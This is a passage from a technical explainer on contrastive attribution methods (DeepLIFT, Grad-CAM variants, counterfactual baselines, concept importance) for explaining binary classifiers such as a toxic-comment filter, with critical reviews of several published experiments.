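Subtracting the maps gives wrong scores if the software has already normalised each one. Suppose a comment contains the insult and the word "silly", and "silly" raises the toxic logit by 1.1 and the harmless logit by 1. "Silly" is then very weak evidence of toxicity, with a log-odds score of 0.1. The table shows the effect of dividing each map by its own largest score.

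| | Insult | "Silly" |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic logit | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Harmless logit | 2.5 | 1 |
| Correct difference | 3 | 0.1 |
| Toxic map, normalised | 1 | 0.2 |
| Harmless map, normalised | 1 | 0.4 |
| Difference of the normalised maps | 0 | −0.2 |

The insult no longer shows up in the difference, and "silly" now appears to be evidence that the comment is harmless. Dividing the maps by 5.5 and 2.5 means explaining z1/5.5 − z0/2.5, which isn't the log-odds. Dividing both maps by the same number would be safe, because it rescales the difference without changing any signs.

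Clipping scores or taking their absolute values before subtracting causes similar errors. The threat in comment B scores −2 for "toxic" and −4 for "harmless", so the correct difference is −2 − (−4) = 2. If the software first sets negative scores to zero, the difference is 0. If it first takes absolute values, the difference is 2 − 4 = −2, which has the wrong sign.

### Subtracting the average class

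DeepLIFT has a built-in correction for softmax classifiers that comes close to a contrastive map. Shrikumar and colleagues compute a feature's score for every class logit, then subtract the average over the classes:

corrected score for class i = score for class i − average score over all n classes

With two classes, the corrected score for "toxic" is

score for z1 − (score for z1 + score for z0) / 2 = (score for z1 − score for z0) / 2

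Subtracting the mean of the two class scores from each one leaves half their difference, so the insult gets 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 for "toxic" and 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 for "harmless". This removes the component the classes share and makes the two maps exact negatives of each other. But the scores for comment B then add up to 2.5 instead of 5, so an auditor must double them before comparing them with scores from a single-output classifier.

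With more than two classes, the corrected score compares a class with the average of all classes rather than with one other class. Subtracting one class's corrected map from another's still gives the ordinary difference between the two classes, because the correction subtracts the same average from both maps.

Shrikumar and colleagues used such differences in a 2017 experiment with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their convolutional network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted the score for the target digit from the score for the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target digit.

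Across 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with its RevealCancel rule moved the log-odds further than the other backpropagation-based methods. Integrated gradients and gradient times input performed about equally well, and increasing the number of integrated gradients steps from 5 to 10 made little difference. Guided backpropagation did poorly, which Shrikumar and colleagues suggest may be because it discards negative gradients. DeepLIFT did worse with the Rescale rule than with RevealCancel.

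The similar results for integrated gradients and gradient times input suggest that saturation inside the network was rare on these images, so the ranking might not hold for networks where saturation is common. The experiment used score differences for every method, so it compares ways of computing the contrast and doesn't test whether the contrast works better than a map of one class.

Comment B shows why attribution should contrast the two classes. An auditor who erases features by their log-odds scores would remove the insult and then the threat, which lowers the log-odds from 3 to −2. If the auditor used the toxic logit alone, they would never remove the threat, because its score for that logit is −2.

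### What a softmax probability contrasts

Explaining a softmax probability is already a form of contrast. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, describe and retest a method that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022. It subtracts from a class's map a weighted average of the maps for all the other classes:

contrast for class t = map for t − sum over other classes s of (weight of s × map for s)

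weight of s = p_s / (1 − p_t)

Each rival class is weighted by its share of the probability not assigned to class t. If a classifier with three classes gives "toxic" 0.6, "spam" 0.3 and "harmless" 0.1, the rivals of "toxic" share the remaining 0.4, so the method subtracts 0.75 times the "spam" map and 0.25 times the "harmless" map from the "toxic" map.

The weights come from the derivative of the softmax. The probability of class t changes with its own logit at a rate of p_t(1 − p_t) and with another class's logit at a rate of −p_t × p_s. By the chain rule,

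gradient of p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) × (gradient of z_t − sum of (weight of s × gradient of z_s))

For most gradient-based methods, explaining the probability therefore gives the weighted contrast multiplied by a single number for the whole map. Integrated gradients is an exception because this number changes along its path. With two classes, the only rival has a weight of 1, so the contrast is the gradient of the log-odds and the number is p(1 − p).

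Eriksson and colleagues reran Wang and Wang's experiments with their own code. The original paper did not link to its code, contained errors in an equation, and gave the limit on pixel changes as 0.001, although the experiments had used 0.003.

In one experiment, researchers used nine networks and nudged the pixels of ImageNet photographs in the direction of their scores. Following the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy, while following the gradient of the class's own logit mainly raised that logit. This confirmed the original finding that a higher logit need not mean a higher probability.

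In another experiment, closer to a binary task, Eriksson and colleagues fine-tuned a network to recognise 200 bird species and selected images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions with positive scores, or only those with negative scores, and blurred the rest. Then they measured each species' share of the top two species' combined probability. This share is the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, so it behaves like the output of a two-class model. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU.

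| Species and regions kept | Share before blurring | After, map of the logit | After, weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely, positive | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Most likely, negative | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second most likely, positive | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second most likely, negative | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The contrast did better than the logit in every row. The biggest gain was for the second species, where keeping the regions marked as supporting it raised its share to 0.759 with the contrast, compared with 0.461 with the logit. The logit maps for the two species looked much alike, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary.

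However, Eriksson and colleagues point out that every result relies on the class probability, so we should expect a method that explains the probability to beat one that explains the logit. This is a fair criticism of the experiments as a comparison of methods, but not of using the contrast, because the auditor wants to explain the classifier's preference, which the probability expresses.

The advantage shrank when one species dominated. On images whose second species had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions gave 0.981 for the logit map and 0.979 for the contrast. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the maps of the many low-probability species cancel each other in the weighted average, leaving only the dominant species' map. A binary classifier has only one other class, whose weight is always 1, so that class's map can't cancel in this way however confident the prediction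 is.

### Contrastive heat maps

Grad-CAM becomes contrastive if it uses the gradients of a difference between logits. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) subtracts the mean, the maximum or a smooth maximum (log-sum-exp) of the other classes' logits from the logit of the class being explained. In a binary classifier, these options are identical because all three equal the other class's logit.

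Their explanation of why ordinary Grad-CAM often works contains an error. They write that the gradient of the true class's logit equals the negative sum of the other logits' gradients because softmax outputs sum to one. This is true of the probabilities, but the logits have no fixed sum. In the toxic-comment classifier, for example, the insult's gradient is 5.5 for the toxic logit and 2.5 for the harmless logit. If the claim were true of logits, every two-output classifier would give opposite maps for its two classes, and a contrastive method would be of little use.

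Piland and colleagues compared their maps with Grad-CAM's using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the mean squared difference between matching cells.

| Logit subtracted | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the others | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Log-sum-exp of the others | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.006 |
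| Maximum of the others | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The mean has been recommended partly because it reproduces Grad-CAM's maps on ordinary networks. But resembling Grad-CAM doesn't make a contrastive map accurate. The maximum compares a class with its strongest rival, which is a different question, and that may be why its maps differ more from Grad-CAM's.

Subtracting the mean of the other logits is the same, apart from a constant factor, as subtracting the mean of all the logits. If subtracting the mean hardly changes the map, the component shared by all 1,000 classes must be small in these networks. This fits the training argument, in which the sum of the final weight vectors keeps its random starting value or shrinks.

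A binary classifier may have a larger shared component than an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes. The average of n random weight vectors is typically about 1/√n as long as a single vector, which is about 3% for 1,000 classes and 71% for two. The ImageNet result is therefore only weak evidence that an auditor can skip the subtraction with two classes.

The subtraction matters more when someone has tampered with the network. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned each network to produce maps that highlight the edges of the image, and compared the maps before and after this training. A smaller difference means the method resisted the manipulation better.

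| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Subtracting the mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

Subtracting the mean helped considerably on three networks but not at all on ConvNeXt. Contrast removes only manipulation that affects all the logits equally. A vendor who knew that the auditor would explain the difference could try to train the network to make the map of that difference misleading instead.

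### Why a shift can appear anywhere on the map

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* extends the argument about shared shifts from whole logits to the cells of a heat map. It starts from HiResCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell of a feature map by that cell's own gradient instead of the map's average gradient. If the network ends in a linear layer without a bias, the cells of a class's HiResCAM map add up to that class's logit.

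Under the paper's shift theorem, adding any grid of numbers M to every class's map doesn't change the probabilities the maps imply. Every logit rises by the sum of the numbers in M, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. Each of the 49 cells in a 7 × 7 map can therefore shift independently. A large value in M could make a patch of background look important for every class.

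ContrastiveCAMs, the paper's own method, subtract one class's map from another's, so M cancels. With two classes, the cells of the contrastive map add up to the log-odds, so step 3 of the procedure can be applied to a heat map. The paper calls the contrastive map unique, but it is unique only in the sense that adding the same shift to every class's map leaves it unchanged. Moving 1 from one cell of the contrastive map to another would change the map but not the sum, and so not the prediction.

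The classifier may still use a part of the photograph whose cell has a score of 0. Each cell in a late layer responds to a wide area of the photograph, so pixels under that cell can affect the prediction through neighbouring cells.

The paper also uses these maps in training. Its loss function penalises scores on the background to encourage the network to rely on the object. One of its tests has two classes, waterbirds and landbirds. In the training images, waterbirds always appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, but some test images reverse this. The table gives averages over three runs with maps of 7 × 7 cells.

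| | Ordinary training | Background penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, usual backgrounds | 98.7% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy, unusual backgrounds | 41.7% | 73.3% |
| Background's share of the absolute scores | 46.1% | 12.9% |

The gain on unusual backgrounds is large, though another method that uses the same object outlines reached 72.7%. The fall in the background's share is less informative, because the loss penalises background scores directly.

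These results do not show that the contrast improves a binary classifier's map. The bird classifier has a single logit, so its ordinary HiResCAM map already explains the log-odds without subtracting a second map. The paper notes that the two methods are equivalent here. The results therefore test the training loss, and the case for the contrast in a two-output classifier still depends on the algebra.

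### A baseline from the other class

Another way to contrast two classes is to change the baseline instead of the target output, using a similar input that the classifier assigns to the other class. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, train an image generator to produce this baseline, which should look realistic and stay close to the original. To explain why an image is a 0 and not a 6, for example, the generator turns the 0 into a 6 by keeping the curve on the left, erasing the top right and closing the lower loop.

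Shih and colleagues argue that subtracting class scores isn't enough when the baseline is a blank image. Along the path from a blank image to a photograph of an apple, the probability of "orange" probably stays near 0, so subtracting the "orange" map changes almost nothing. This objection applies to classifiers with many classes. With two, any rise in one probability is an equal fall in the other, so neither map can stay blank while the other changes. Shih and colleagues accept that, for a binary classifier, explaining one class against another is the same task as explaining it against all others, but they report that their baselines still improve the binary classifier's maps.

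In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) also generate an image of the other class and use it as the baseline. They keep only pairs in which the classifier gives the generated image's intended class a probability of at least 0.8. To test a map, they copy the highlighted pixels from the original into the generated image and measure how far the original class's probability recovers. They repeat this for larger and larger areas to produce a score from 0 to 1. A high score means that copying a small area was enough.

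One of the datasets has two classes, images with an even number of triangles and images with an odd number. The table gives the scores for this dataset.

| Method | Ordinary version | With the other-class image |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Gradient times input | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.43 | 0.95 |

These are big improvements, but the test favours the new versions because it copies pixels into the same generated image that they, unlike the ordinary versions, used as a baseline. Highlighting the pixels where the two images differ also scored 0.90, without any information from the classifier, so most of the improvement in this experiment seems to come from the generator. On microscope images of synapses, with six classes, the pixel difference scored only 0.63 and DeepLIFT with the other-class image scored 0.79, so the attribution method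 did help there.

A generator can make an odd number of triangles even by adding or removing one, so the map highlights that triangle. But the classifier's answer depends on all the triangles in the image. The map therefore shows one change that would reverse the decision, and can leave out much of what the classifier used to reach it.

The same thing happens with comment B. The smallest edit that stops the site from flagging it is to delete the insult. The remaining comment contains only a threat and has log-odds of 0. The table compares this baseline with the empty comment.

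| Baseline | Insult, log-odds | Threat, log-odds | Total | Insult, toxic logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty comment | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Comment with only the threat | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5.5 |

As with Pairwise Shapley Values, a feature that the two inputs share scores 0. An auditor can't conclude from the threat's 0 that the classifier ignored it, because the insult alone wouldn't have produced such a high probability.

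The last column shows that the new baseline doesn't remove the shared component. The insult differs between the two comments, so its score for the toxic logit still includes the 4 that it adds to both logits. An auditor who uses a baseline from the other class should still explain the log-odds.

This approach has practical limits too. Eckstein and colleagues had to discard images that the generator failed to convert, which may bias the results. The generator can also miss some differences between the classes, and the conversion works only if the classes look fairly similar. Training a generator for each pair of classes takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, but a binary classifier has only one pair.

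### Supporting one class or suppressing the other

The main objection to contrastive attribution is that a score for the difference between two logits doesn't show how much each logit changed. An insult with a log-odds score of 3 might raise the toxic logit by 3 or lower the harmless logit by 3, with the other logit unchanged. The contrastive map gives the same score in both cases, though it seems natural to describe the first as evidence for "toxic" and the second as evidence against "harmless".

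Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, offer a way to recover the missing detail. Their features are concepts, meaning recurring visual patterns that they extract from a network's internal activations, with ten for each class. They apply integrated gradients to the difference between two logits, then split each concept's score into two parts:

contrastive score = support for the chosen class + suppression of the rival

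Support is the concept's score for the chosen class's logit. Suppression is the negative of its score for the rival class's logit. A concept that raises both logits therefore has positive support and negative suppression.

Visser and colleagues illustrate this with a network that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Several concepts that matter for "beagle" also raise the foxhound logit, so much of their effect cancels when the two logits are compared. One of them raises the foxhound logit more than the beagle logit, although an ordinary importance chart for "beagle" would show it as evidence for that class. The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and in that comparison more concepts clearly favour "beagle".

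Visser and colleagues also tested the contrastive scores on 202 pairs of ImageNet classes by removing the two highest-ranked concepts from the activations. This generally moved the difference between the logits further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. It also moved the difference further than removing the concepts that mattered most to the chosen class, especially for concepts that favoured the rival. Like the bird experiment, this test measures the quantity that the method explains. They also warn against relying on the exact size of the scores, because the concepts reproduce the activations only approximately.

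The split into support and suppression is harder to defend than the total. Adding the same function to both logits changes support and suppression by equal and opposite amounts. Here are four versions of the toxic-comment classifier that give every comment the same probabilities:

| Insult's score for the toxic logit | Insult's score for the harmless logit | Support for "toxic" | Suppression of "harmless" | Log-odds score |
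|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | −2.5 | 3 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The classifiers in the three rows treat all comments identically, yet an auditor who looked at the split would describe the insult as supporting "toxic" in the first row, suppressing "harmless" in the second and supporting both classes in the third. With two classes, making "toxic" more likely is the same as making "harmless" less likely, so the distinction drawn in the objection doesn't exist in the classifier's decisions.

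The last row comes from subtracting the average of the two logits from each, as DeepLIFT's correction does. This removes the arbitrary part, but it also makes support and suppression always equal, so splitting the total into the two gives no extra information. Using the two log-probabilities instead of the logits also avoids the arbitrary part, but any imbalance between their scores reflects saturation rather than two separate kinds of evidence.

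The two logit scores can still help engineers understand how a particular network computes its answer. A large shared component could reveal tampering or help explain why two training runs give different single-logit maps. An auditor who reports both scores beside their difference should note that the scores can change without any change in the classifier's behaviour.

With more than two classes, the split can be meaningful because the other classes provide something to compare with. If the average logit over all 1,000 ImageNet classes is subtracted from each breed's logit, support shows whether a concept favours "beagle" over the average class, and suppression shows whether it favours the average class over "foxhound". A pattern shared by most dogs would then raise both breeds relative to cars and teapots. Visser and colleagues don't subtract this average, but DiffGradCAM's results suggest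 that subtracting it would often change little in networks trained on ImageNet.

The same applies when the website asks a language model to answer "yes" or "no". In the earlier example, the instruction "Answer yes or no" raises both log-probabilities by 3.18, so the difference between the two changes is 0. Showing both changes beside the difference lets the auditor see that the instruction made both answers far more likely without favouring either.
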